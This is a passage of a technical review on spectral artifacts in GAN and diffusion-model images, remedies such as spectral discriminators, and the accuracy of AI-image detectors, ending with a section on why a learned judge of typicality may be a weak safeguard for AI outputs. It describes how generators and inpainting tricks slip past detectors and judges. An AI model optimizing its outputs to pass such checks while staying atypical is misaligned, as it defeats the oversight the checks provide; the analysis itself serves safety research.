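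Jung and Keuper also tested the detector by Wang and colleagues, which uses pixels. When DCGAN was trained with the spectral discriminator, the detector's accuracy on its images fell from 81% to 66% at a width of 64 pixels and from 96% to 85% at 256. At 128, accuracy barely changed for three of the four GANs. They infer that the spectral artifacts are also detectable in the pixels, but other traces evidently remained.

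Adding the spectral discriminator to a finished StyleGAN2 model and continuing training shrank the gap between the average spectra by about four fifths. However, FID rose from 2.73 to 3.33, and the linear classifier's accuracy fell only from about 95% to 88%.

### Why the same reduced spectrum can belong to different images

A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, while its reduced spectrum has fewer than 50. Averaging over directions removes the difference between vertical and horizontal stripes. The power spectrum also leaves out the position of each wave, and edges exist only where many waves line up. When Jiang and colleagues reconstructed an image by matching only the strengths of its waves, they got irregular patches of colour, and when they matched only the positions, the result looked like noise.

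The gradient of a spectral discriminator has the same limitation. Suppose the discriminator's raw score is $t = b + \sum_r v_r \tilde S(r)$, where $\tilde S(r)$ is the average power of the $n_r$ waves at radius $r$. Since the power of a wave is $|\hat I(k,l)|^2$, the change to the image that raises the score fastest is

$$\Delta \hat I(k,l) \propto \frac{v_r}{n_r}\,\hat I(k,l)$$

Each wave grows or shrinks without moving, and all waves at the same radius change by the same percentage, as they would under a blurring or sharpening filter. The spectral discriminator can therefore signal that an image has too much power at some radius, but only the ordinary discriminator can signal where an edge belongs or whether the excess power comes from a regular grid or from hair.

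A generator can also fool a spectral discriminator by changing parts of the image where the changes don't improve quality. When Schwarz and colleagues added a spectral discriminator to a StyleGAN2 trained on dogs, further training corrected the spectrum mainly by changing the backgrounds, and the images looked worse.

### Reweighting images by their spectra

In SSD-GAN, Chen and colleagues block the gradient through the classifier of reduced spectra. They found that this gradient made the GAN worse and attributed this to the information missing from the reduced spectrum.

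Let $C$ be the spectral classifier's estimate that an image is real and $D$ the ordinary discriminator's. SSD-GAN combines them as

$$D^{ss} = \lambda D + (1-\lambda)\,C$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ in most experiments. The generator minimizes $-\log D^{ss}$. With $C$ held constant, the derivative with respect to the image is

$$-\frac{\lambda\nabla D}{\lambda D+(1-\lambda)C} = -\frac{\nabla D}{D + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}C}$$

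The ordinary non-saturating loss has the derivative $-\nabla D/D$. Both point in the same direction for any given image. SSD-GAN only multiplies the ordinary correction by a factor, which for $\lambda = 0.5$ is

$$\frac{D}{D+C}$$

For a generated image with $D = 0.2$, the factor is 1 if the spectral classifier firmly rejects the image ($C = 0$), so the correction has its usual size. If the classifier firmly accepts it ($C = 1$), the correction shrinks to a sixth of that size. The factor never exceeds 1, so SSD-GAN emphasizes images with poor spectra by shrinking the corrections for the others.

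If the ordinary discriminator's gradient contains no information about a frequency, reweighting the gradient cannot add it. Reweighting can still improve the average spectrum, for example by changing the generator most where it produces images with poor spectra. It can also amplify weak but useful corrections that are more common in those images.

The discriminator's own training changes in the opposite direction. For a generated image, the factor is

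$$\frac{1-D}{(1-D)+(1-C)}$$

With $D = 0.2$, it is 1 when the spectrum looks real and 0.44 when it looks generated. The ordinary discriminator therefore learns less from the images with the most obvious spectral flaws. Chen and colleagues see this as a focus on hard examples, because the spectral classifier cannot help with images whose spectra look real. But it may also slow the discriminator's learning about spectral flaws, and the generator can learn about those flaws only from the discriminator's gradient.

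On face photographs at 1024 by 1024 pixels, SSD-GAN lowered StyleGAN's FID from 4.40 to 4.06. The baseline matches the figure Karras, Laine and Aila published, so a difference between training runs could account for part of the improvement. The average spectrum of the generated images moved closer to that of the photographs, but errors remained in the corners, which hold the highest diagonal frequencies. Chen and colleagues suggest that compression had left little information at those frequencies in the photographs.

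The improvements with SNGAN were larger, as these FID scores show:

| Training | CIFAR-100, 32 pixels | STL-10, 48 pixels | Bedrooms, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 22.61 | 39.56 | 25.87 |
| With a spectral term in the loss | 21.39 | 38.16 | 16.95 |
| With SSD-GAN's reweighting | 19.28 | 36.41 | 15.17 |
| With both | 19.25 | 35.41 | 10.61 |

Chen and colleagues consider the two methods complementary because one changes the generator's loss and the other changes the discriminator. On bedroom images, combining them was clearly better than using either alone, but on CIFAR-100, adding the spectral term gave almost no improvement over reweighting alone.

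### Wavelets and hidden high frequencies

SWAGAN, a GAN by Gal and colleagues, trains the generator and discriminator on wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. These coefficients separate the differences between neighbouring pixels from their average, so the discriminator receives fine detail separately from coarse shapes. Schwarz and colleagues point out that this separates patterns by frequency, not by strength. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 101, their difference is a separate number but still tiny compared with their average.

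Li and colleagues found that SNGAN's discriminator relied too heavily on high frequencies, and they propose the opposite remedy. Their high-frequency filter (HFF) removes high frequencies from both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. High-frequency confusion (HFC) instead gives generated images the high frequencies of real ones. With either method, the discriminator can no longer recognize generated images by their fine detail and has to use coarser content.

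The discriminator's gradient is exactly zero at the frequencies the filter removes, so the generator's high frequencies depend on its architecture and on side effects of learning the low ones. The filter may still be worthwhile for someone who wants better shapes, but while it is in place, no amount of training will make the discriminator penalize errors at the removed frequencies. A detector that receives the unfiltered images can use everything the filter removed.

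### A comparison in full GAN training

Schwarz and colleagues compared three of these remedies on a smaller version of ProGAN, using 64 by 64 pixel images of faces and 128 by 128 pixel images of cats. To measure the remaining spectral flaws, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the fitted values that Dzanic and colleagues' detector uses. Lower classifier accuracy is better, and 50% is ideal.

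| Discriminator | Faces, accuracy | Faces, FID | Cats, accuracy | Cats, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 31.0 | 88% | 106.1 |
| Wavelets | 73% | 39.8 | 74% | 122.5 |
| SSD-GAN's reweighting | 73% | 33.7 | 77% | 119.3 |
| Added spectral discriminator | 62% | 31.0 | 62% | 114.6 |

The spectral discriminator did best on both collections. Wavelets and reweighting did not change accuracy on faces, and both worsened FID. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that reweighting improved FID on every collection. When Schwarz and colleagues applied reweighting to SNGAN and the cat photographs, accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, but FID still rose from 78.0 to 80.6.

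The type of upsampling still mattered with the spectral discriminator. For generators with zero insertion, the classifier was 66% accurate on faces and 77% on cats, compared with 62% on both for nearest-neighbour interpolation. The spectral discriminator greatly reduced the peak that zero insertion leaves at the highest frequency, but some excess remained. A spectral discriminator gives the generator less guidance than a loss that compares each image's spectrum with the correct one, because it only classifies spectra as real or fake.

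Schwarz and colleagues then added the spectral discriminator to finished StyleGAN2 models and continued training for 2.5 million images:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces, 1024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The researchers used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and kept 10% for testing, so each accuracy was measured on about 200 images. The margin of error for the 80% figure is between 5 and 6 percentage points. For faces, the drop from 99% to 94% means about 12 mistakes instead of 2, so the classifier probably became less accurate, but the size of the change is uncertain. The drop for dogs is far too large to be due to chance.

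Only the dog images lost their peak at the highest frequency, and they had the largest increase in FID. Schwarz and colleagues see a trade-off in existing GANs between image quality and a correct spectrum. The table compares each model before and after additional training, so it does not separate the effect of the spectral discriminator from that of the additional training.

The accuracies may also understate the remaining flaws. In the SNGAN test, accuracy was almost the same with wavelets (59%) and with the spectral discriminator (58%), but the plotted spectra matched those of real images more closely with the spectral discriminator. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that a classifier based on the fitted values can sometimes give too favourable a result.

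Jung and Keuper's plots for StyleGAN2 had looked much better than those of Schwarz and colleagues. Together, the two groups traced the difference to the order of two operations. Jung and Keuper took the logarithm of each image's spectrum and then averaged, while Schwarz and colleagues averaged first. Suppose that, at the highest frequency, nine out of ten images have a power of 1 and the other has a power of 1,000. Averaging the logarithms gives a typical power of about 2, but averaging first gives about 101. The peak was significant only when the researchers averaged first, which suggests that it is very strong in some images and weak or absent in most.

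### What FID can miss

All of these comparisons use FID to judge image quality, but FID is a poor measure of improvements at high frequencies. Chen and colleagues point out that the network FID uses loses some high-frequency information when it reduces a large image to a short list of features, much as they believe a discriminator does.

For large images, part of the loss occurs before the network computes any features. Standard FID software resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels. For an image 1024 pixels wide and high, this lowers the highest frequency that can be represented in each direction from 512 cycles to 149, which excludes about 91% of the frequencies in the original spectrum. Depending on the software, the excluded frequencies mostly disappear or cause aliasing, which may affect the score unpredictably. Small images don't have this problem because the software enlarges them.

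As with StyleGAN, a low FID did not make StyleGAN2's faces hard to detect. Jung and Keuper report an FID of 2.84, the best score on that collection at the time. A linear classifier trained on reduced spectra still reached 97.9% accuracy after 1,000 passes through the training data and 99.1% after 40,000.

If a spectral discriminator improves the highest frequencies but slightly disturbs the shapes, FID reflects the damage and little of the improvement. The small FID increases for faces in StyleGAN2 are therefore weak evidence that the images became worse overall. For dogs, however, Schwarz and colleagues also saw a loss of quality in the images themselves.

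## Spectral traces in diffusion models and their decoders

The remedies for GANs changed the generator, the discriminator or the loss, and each change affected both networks through training. Diffusion models allow a cleaner comparison because many are trained without a discriminator. If images from those models also have the wrong spectrum, something other than a discriminator must be responsible.

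### How a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, summarize the usual method. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the last mixture is almost pure noise. A network estimates the noise from the mixture and the step number. Its loss is the mean squared error between the true and estimated noise. To make a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

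Some diffusion models, including DDPM and its successors IDDPM and ADM, work directly on pixels. Latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the training images into small grids of values. The diffusion model generates a grid of this kind, and the VAE's decoder enlarges it into a full-size image.

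A decoder that minimizes only squared error tends to produce the average of all the images that fit the compressed grid. Shirvani explains that this average is blurry, so developers add other losses. Ricker and colleagues note that LDM, the original latent diffusion model, uses an adversarially trained autoencoder, and that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion is based on LDM. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) write in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that modern VAEs generally combine squared error with an adversarial loss and a perceptual loss, which compares features from a trained image classifier. An image from a latent diffusion model therefore comes from an upsampling network that learned partly from a discriminator, much like a GAN's generator.

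### Peaks in some models, missing detail in others

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, looked for fixed patterns in the output of GANs and diffusion models. They used a denoising filter to remove most of each image's content, averaged the residuals of 1,000 images from the same generator, and computed the Fourier transform of the average. Averaging shrinks anything that varies randomly between images to about 1/32 of its size, while a pattern at the same position in every image keeps its full strength.

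All the tested GANs had strong peaks, as did LDM and Stable Diffusion. The peaks were much weaker in ADM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Latent decoders could explain this difference among the diffusion models, but not the strong peaks in GLIDE, another OpenAI model, which has no latent decoder. In GLIDE, one diffusion model makes a small image and another enlarges it, and neither is trained with a discriminator. DALL-E 2 enlarges its images in a similar way, so that design alone does not explain GLIDE's peaks.

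Other studies disagree about which models have peaks. *GenImage* (2023), whose benchmark Grommelt and colleagues later examined for compression bias, also averages 1,000 filtered images per source. It reports a regular grid for BigGAN and few artifacts for diffusion models, although the benchmark includes Stable Diffusion and GLIDE. *DiffusionFace* (2024) compares average spectra of 3,000 faces per method and reports visible artifacts for LDM, but ranks Stable Diffusion's text-to-image output among the closest to real photographs. The researchers judged the plots by eye and used different images and preprocessing, so a faint peak could be visible in one study's plot and not in another's.

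Leaving out the diffusion step tests the decoder more directly. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* cites evidence that photographs passed only through a generative model's autoencoder acquire artifacts similar to those of fully generated images. Stable Diffusion's decoder enlarges its input grid eightfold in each direction, which would explain patterns that repeat every eight pixels.

Ricker and colleagues compared five GANs and five diffusion models, all trained on photographs of bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels. They found no GAN-like grid in the diffusion images, but the diffusion models tended to produce too little power at high frequencies. *DiffusionFace* also reports departures at high frequencies for DDPM and for DDIM and PNDM, two faster ways of generating images with such models.

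Ricker and colleagues attribute the shortage to the training objective, which they say favours perceived quality over accurate fine detail. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. At one frequency and one step, let $s$ be the power of the image's wave divided by the power of the noise. A network that treats everything at this frequency as noise makes a squared error of $s$, measured in units of the noise power. The best linear estimate makes an error of $s/(1+s)$. Ignoring the image therefore adds only

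$$s - \frac{s}{1+s} = \frac{s^2}{1+s}$$

to the loss. In a typical photograph 256 pixels wide, the fastest wave along a row has 1/16,384 of the power of the slowest. At a step where the slowest wave has 100 times the power of the noise, $s$ is about 0.006 for the fastest one, and ignoring that wave costs only 0.00004. It matters to the loss only in steps with very little noise. A network that has not learned it will remove it along with the noise, which leaves too little fine detail.

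DDPM and ADM have no discriminator, so a discriminator cannot have caused this shortage of fine detail in their images. This does not rule out a role for discriminators in GAN artifacts. A grid or an excess of high frequencies is a different error from a shortage of fine detail, and a discriminator could still fail to penalize errors that it did not cause.

### GAN detectors on diffusion images

The detectors that Gragnaniello and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained on ProGAN did much worse on diffusion images. Ricker and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random generated image above a random real one. They also measured the share of generated images caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% of photographs. These are the results for Gragnaniello and colleagues' detector on bedrooms:

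| Generator | Works on | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five GANs | Pixels | 100.0 | 99.7% |
| DDPM | Pixels | 96.5 | 39.1% |
| IDDPM | Pixels | 94.3 | 25.7% |
| PNDM | Pixels | 91.6 | 16.6% |
| ADM | Pixels | 77.8 | 5.2% |
| LDM | Compressed grid | 96.7 | 42.1% |

LDM was the easiest diffusion model to detect, as one would expect if an adversarially trained decoder leaves GAN-like traces. But its margin over DDPM is tiny, and the gap in detectability between DDPM and ADM is far larger. These results do not separate the decoder's effect from that of the models' other differences.

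When Ricker and colleagues retrained Wang and colleagues' detector on images from each diffusion model, it became nearly perfect at detecting that model's images. After training on ADM images alone, it caught more than 90% of the images from every other diffusion model they tested, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Diffusion images therefore differ from photographs in ways that a classifier can learn, even where no GAN-like grid is visible.

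Corvi and colleagues ran a similar test on the spectral detector by Zhang and colleagues. Trained on ProGAN, the detector had an AUC of 99.2 on ProGAN, 74.7 on Stable Diffusion and 53.3 on ADM. On StyleGAN3 its AUC was 4.4, so it nearly always ranked StyleGAN3's images as more realistic than the photographs. StyleGAN3's designers had worked to remove the traces that this detector is designed to detect. When Corvi and colleagues cropped, resized and compressed both the real and the generated images, the detector's AUC fell to 48.5 even on ProGAN.

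They also trained Gragnaniello and colleagues' network on LDM images. On resized and compressed images, it reached an AUC of 100 on Stable Diffusion but only 81.9 on ADM and 74.2 on DALL-E 2. LDM and Stable Diffusion evidently share traces that ADM and DALL-E 2 mostly lack.

### Restoring the original pixels

Nebioglu and colleagues isolated the decoder's traces using inpainting, in which a model replaces a selected part of a photograph. A latent diffusion model passes the entire photograph through its autoencoder, so every pixel changes slightly, including those outside the selected part. Their method, Inpainting Exchange (INP-X), copies the original pixels back outside the selected part, which removes the decoder's traces there and leaves the generated content unchanged.

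They built 30,000 sets of three images, each consisting of a photograph, its inpainted version and the version with restored pixels. They used three latent diffusion models for the inpainting. All the images went through the same JPEG compression, so file format cannot explain differences between them. Half of the edited regions covered less than about 4% of the image.

Restoring the pixels brought the spectra closer to those of the photographs, but by very different amounts. These are the mean squared differences, multiplied by 1,000:

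| Photographs | Standard inpainting | Pixels restored | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN-RGBD (indoor scenes) | 23.42 | 1.94 | 92% |
| OpenImages (varied subjects) | 17.13 | 1.92 | 89% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.47 | 5.89 | 49% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 15.31 | 12.87 | 16% |

Nebioglu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder reproduces faces better than cluttered scenes. That could explain why restoring the background of a face image changes little, but not why such a large difference remains. Once the background is restored, the remaining difference can only come from the edited region and its border. On faces, these evidently accounted for most of the spectral difference from the start, so the decoder's effect on the background is not the main spectral error in every collection.

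Most detectors that had worked on standard inpainting nevertheless failed once the original pixels were back. The accuracies are for equal numbers of real and edited images:

| Detector | Standard inpainting | Pixels restored |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Corvi and colleagues | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
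| SPAI (learns from spectra) | 66.1% | 54.2% |
| Synthbuster (uses spectral peaks) | 61.5% | 59.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50.3% | 50.1% |

B-Free, the detector from *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm*, scores higher because of images with large edits. It detected 99% of restored images when the edit covered more than 40% of the area, but only 51% when the edit covered less than 5%. With standard inpainting, it detected 95% of images with edits this small.

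Small edits are harder to find for any detector, but that cannot explain the gap, because both versions contain exactly the same generated pixels. Nebioglu and colleagues also varied the parts of the image separately and recorded how often Corvi and colleagues' detector labelled the result "generated":

| Image | Labelled "generated" |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | 91% |
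| Original pixels in the selected region, decoded background | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | 89% |
| Generated region, original background | 11% |

The detector responded almost entirely to the decoded background. The generated region also has usable traces, since the detector was about 75% accurate when it received only that region, but a small region contributed too little in a whole image.

Nebioglu and colleagues measured how far the background's spectrum was from the original after each step, to find out which step changes it. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97.3% of the final distance, and the diffusion process added less than 2%. This is strong evidence that the background trace comes from the autoencoder. We can infer little from it about the traces that diffusion leaves in newly generated content, because the background contains no such content.

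The same limit applies to the comparison with RePaint, an inpainting model that works on pixels. The detector performed near chance on RePaint's output, but RePaint leaves the background unchanged, so the background had no decoder traces to detect. The result does not show that pixel diffusion leaves no traces in the content it generates.

### What the decoder's discriminator left in place

The detector flagged 91% of the photographs passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and 1% of the originals. By the bound on total variation distance, the two distributions are at least about 0.90 apart, even though the decoder was trained with a discriminator. This is therefore another blind spot in the sense used so far.

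But the adversarial loss was only one of several, and squared error works against it. Nebioglu and colleagues prove that a decoder trained only on squared error loses power at high frequencies. If $x$ is the photograph and $\tilde x$ is the average of all photographs that share its compressed grid, then at every frequency $\omega$

$$S_x(\omega) = S_{\tilde x}(\omega) + \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{F}[x-\tilde x](\omega)\big|^2$$

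where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The power of the photographs equals the power of the reconstructions plus the power of the error, so whatever the compressed grid fails to record is missing from the output. Camera noise and fine grain are the obvious losses.

A decoder could replace the lost grain with new grain that has the right spectrum. But if the lost grain has variance $\sigma^2$, omitting it gives a squared error of $\sigma^2$, while adding unrelated grain of the same strength gives $2\sigma^2$, because the new grain is wrong and the original is still missing. Squared error therefore penalizes the change that would correct the spectrum, and a discriminator has to outweigh that penalty.

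The decoder's discriminator may have responded too weakly to the missing grain, or its response may have been strong enough but outweighed by the other losses. Training the same autoencoder with different weights on the adversarial loss would help distinguish these explanations, as would training a fresh copy of the discriminator against the finished decoder.

Some of the decoder's changes are visible. In a test, 153 people identified 63.8% of the inpainted images as edited, but only 56.2% of those with restored pixels. The difference was 15.5 percentage points for faces and less than one point for indoor scenes.

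### An upturn at the end of the spectrum

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, describe a trace that they found in many kinds of generator. The reduced spectrum of a photograph keeps falling up to the highest frequency. In generated images, it falls for most of the range and then turns upward near the end. They measure the size of this upturn as

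$$\Delta = \log_{10} S(1) - \min_{\rho \ge \rho_0}\log_{10} S(\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\rho_0$ marks the beginning of the range they examine, which is 0.7 in their plots. For photographs that passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, $\Delta$ was 0.14, meaning that power at the very end was about 38% higher than at the lowest point.

The upturn is consistent with the loss of high frequencies that Nebioglu and colleagues describe, because a spectrum can lie below that of the photographs throughout the upper range and still rise at the highest frequencies. It differs from the excess that Chandrasegaran and colleagues removed by replacing zero insertion, because Li and colleagues report the upturn in generators whose last upsampling step does not insert zeros.

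They attribute it to the new frequencies that the nonlinear steps between convolutions create. Squaring a wave, for example, creates one at twice the frequency:

$$\cos^2(kt) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2kt)$$

More generally, a polynomial of degree $d$ raises the highest frequency from $M$ to $dM$. The wave at frequency $dM$ has strength $a_d(\hat x_M)^d$, where $a_d$ is the polynomial's leading coefficient and $\hat x_M$ is the strength of the original wave. Li and colleagues argue that repeated nonlinear steps create ever higher frequencies, called harmonics, and that the trained convolutions between these steps let the harmonics accumulate at the end of the spectrum.

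They tested the idea on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, using photographs and pink noise, a random pattern whose power falls with frequency:

| Autoencoder | $\Delta$, pink noise | $\Delta$, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with its normal nonlinear steps | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Trained, nonlinear steps removed | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random weights, normal nonlinear steps | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Replacing the nonlinear function with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, strengthened the upturn. Li and colleagues saw similar behavior in eight other autoencoders after changing the models' nonlinear functions or weights.

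These tests are good evidence that the upturn in a trained autoencoder depends on its nonlinear steps, but weaker evidence for the proposed accumulation of harmonics. The weights had adapted to the original nonlinear function, so removing or replacing it without retraining disturbs everything the network computes. A network trained from the start with a different function might behave differently.

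The mathematical model also leaves out the pixel grid. On a row of 64 values, the highest possible frequency is 32. Squaring a wave at 20 should create one at 40, but on this grid it reappears at 24. Squaring a wave at 30 should create one at 60, which reappears at 4. New harmonics fold back across the whole spectrum, so the model does not explain why they would collect at its end. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they also omit upsampling, normalization and other parts of real networks, and that their theorem does not imply that trained filters must strengthen the harmonics.

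Upsampling may explain the rest. Nearest-neighbour interpolation removes pixel-to-pixel alternation, but later nonlinear steps can restore it, as with the frequency-swapped faces. In a generator that uses this interpolation, some power at the highest frequencies would then depend on nonlinear steps even without a long chain of harmonics.

Training roughly tripled the upturn for pink noise relative to random weights. The loss for this kind of autoencoder includes a discriminator, which evidently did not prevent the increase. The experiment cannot show whether the discriminator contributed, because Li and colleagues did not compare training with and without the adversarial loss.

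No one has also shown that the upturn occurs without a discriminator. Li and colleagues report it in BigGAN, latent diffusion models, the commercial generator Midjourney and an autoregressive model that also relies on a decoder, among others. A pixel-based diffusion model such as ADM would be a better test, because a discriminator could not have caused an upturn there. If ADM showed no upturn, that would suggest that adversarial training or the upsampling decoder causes it.

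In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the network's design and task affect which traces remain. They processed the same photographs with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and SRGAN, a GAN that restores detail to degraded images. Both networks had learned partly from a discriminator, but a detector trained on the autoencoder's output did better on diffusion images, while one trained on SRGAN's output did better on GAN images.

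### How reliable frequency-based detection is now

Detectors designed around the traces of older generators often fail on newer ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested released detectors on EvalGEN, a collection of images from five recent generators, including FLUX and OmniGen, and two of the detectors missed almost all of the images. NPR, which detects the relations between neighbouring pixels that upsampling creates, scored 2.9% on average, and SAFE, which relies on high frequencies, scored 1.1%. The researchers call these figures balanced accuracy, but scores so far below 50% probably reflect mainly the share of generated images caught.

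Training on newer images helps, but spectra alone no longer give the near-perfect results that Frank and colleagues obtained on GAN faces. In *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) trained several networks on the Fourier spectra of photographs and of images from Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The networks were about 85% accurate, even though they were tested on the same five generators they were trained on. Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels probably removed some of the evidence.

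Combining spectra with pixels works better. *S2F-Net* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.5% accuracy on a benchmark of 17 generators. It also notes that diffusion images lack the concentrations of high-frequency power typical of GANs. The method by Li, Zhang and colleagues uses spectra only during training, and the finished detector receives ordinary pixels. It averaged 97.0% over nine benchmarks, compared with 94.2% for the same network without spectra and 96.0% when the finished detector also received spectra.

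On GenImage, the accuracy of Li and colleagues' detector fell by only 2.4 percentage points when JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 60, and by 1.4 points when images shrank to half their width and height. This is a large improvement over the early spectral detectors, but partial edits may still defeat the detector. Its training builds on that of DDA, which fell from 97.6% to 58.4% when Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original background, and Li and colleagues do not report testing their detector this way.

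Editing software already commonly produces such images. Nebioglu and colleagues tried three tools with options that preserve the background, including Photoshop's Generative Fill. The detector by Corvi and colleagues was only 57% to 58% accurate on the tools' output, without any further processing. For fully generated images, the main uncertainty is how quickly the traces change. The generators named in these benchmarks all appeared before 2026, so even the best scores are weak evidence of how well detectors work on newer ones.

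## What the blind spots imply for learned judges of typicality

A GAN's discriminator scores how closely a new image resembles a set of real ones. Any learned model that does this for some kind of item is a judge of typicality. AI safety researchers have considered using such judges to keep a system's outputs ordinary by rejecting those too far from familiar examples. Spectral artifacts are relevant to this proposal because they are differences from real images that remained after the generator was trained against a judge.

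### Keeping outputs close to familiar examples

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) explains the problem using screwdrivers. An AI system receives 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects, and has to make new screwdrivers. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two sets, extremely tiny screwdrivers may satisfy the rule and may be cheaper to make. If its rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, it can't make anything, because it can't copy any of them exactly. Taylor and colleagues want a rule between these extremes, which they call a conservative concept, that excludes edge cases but allows new, ordinary screwdrivers.

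Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these examples but also includes infinitely many numbers unlike them. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and is more conservative.

In *conservative concept*, the version of this article on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky applies the idea to a system that makes burritos. A system that learns the simplest rule will avoid a poison only if its developers think to include burritos containing it among the negative examples. A conservative rule might exclude all poisons, because none of the good burritos contained any. But Yudkowsky warns that a powerful optimizer may search for loopholes in the definition of "conservative".

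Taylor and colleagues discuss GANs as an obvious way to learn such a concept, with a critic trained to tell the system's screwdrivers from real ones. Their main doubt is that the critic may be too good, because a system may be able to distinguish objects much more precisely than it can make them. For instance, it may lack the exact shades of paint in the examples. In a separate discussion of systems that imitate human answers to questions, they consider a critic that is too weak. If it can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the system learns only to write grammatical answers.

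GAN images are evidence for both concerns. Frank and colleagues' linear detector rejected every StyleGAN face in its test set, however convincing the face looked, while StyleGAN's own discriminator had not penalized the frequency artifacts. A judge that reacted to every difference would reject everything the generator makes, so a usable judge has to ignore some differences, but it is hard to make sure that it ignores only harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest extracting the important features of the examples and requiring new items to match only those, but they note that the feature extractor may itself accept strange items.

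### The argument from blind spots

The history of spectral artifacts suggests an argument against trusting such a judge:

1. Training against a judge corrects only the differences that the judge penalizes.
2. Other differences stay as the producer's design happened to leave them, unless some other part of the objective rewards changing them.
3. The judge and the producer may have limits in common, so the judge may miss the errors that the producer tends to make.

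If these statements are true, then the judge's approval is weak evidence that the output of a producer trained against it is typical.

The strength of a judge's approval as evidence that an item is typical depends on how often the judge approves typical and atypical items. Suppose it approves 95% of typical items and 5% of atypical ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that an item is typical by 19. Now suppose a producer trains against the judge until nearly everything it makes is approved. The judge approves most of the remaining atypical items, so both approval rates are close to 100% and approval hardly changes the odds. The training may still have helped a lot by removing the atypical items that the judge penalized, but the judge's scores can no longer show how many others are left.

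The generator's gradient comes from the discriminator, so training mostly corrects only the differences the discriminator penalizes, although correcting one feature can also improve another by accident. There is experimental support for the claim that unpenalized features keep the generator's defaults. With discriminators of the same design, Chandrasegaran and colleagues got a good spectrum from generators that upsample by interpolation and a poor one from generators that upsample by zero insertion.

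The claim that generators and discriminators share limits is less certain, because a shared design doesn't guarantee a shared blind spot. Both are usually convolutional networks, and both can cause checkerboards. But Frank and colleagues' small detector was also a convolutional network, and it easily found the traces even from pixels.

### A theorem about discriminators of limited size

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that a generator with a limited repertoire of images can satisfy any discriminator of limited size. They measure how well discriminators can separate two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ by what they call the neural net distance. In its simplest form, it is

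$$d_{NN}(\mu,\nu) = \max_D \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}D(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}D(x)\,\Big|$$

where $D$ can be any setting of a given network with $p$ parameters and an output between 0 and 1. If $D$ could be any function at all with outputs in that range, this would be the total variation distance.

Now draw $m$ images independently from the real distribution $\mu$, and let $\hat\mu$ be a generator that outputs only these images, each with equal probability. The theorem states that there is a constant $c$ such that if

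$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$, the neural net distance between $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The parameters must lie within a bounded range, and $L$ limits how quickly the network's output changes as they change. A more general version covers other GAN losses if they are bounded and not too steep. This excludes the plain logarithm but includes a slightly modified one.

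The proof relies on similar parameter settings giving similar outputs. This means a finite set of networks, whose number grows roughly like $e^{p\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}$, can represent all possible settings. For any one network, the chance that its average output over the $m$ images differs noticeably from its average over the whole real distribution falls exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 m$. When $m$ is large enough, this chance is tiny even after multiplying it by the number of networks.

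If no single image has positive probability under $\mu$, the total variation distance between the same two distributions is 1, and a detector that had memorized the $m$ images would make no errors. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the discriminator more real images does not help, because its number of parameters sets the limit.

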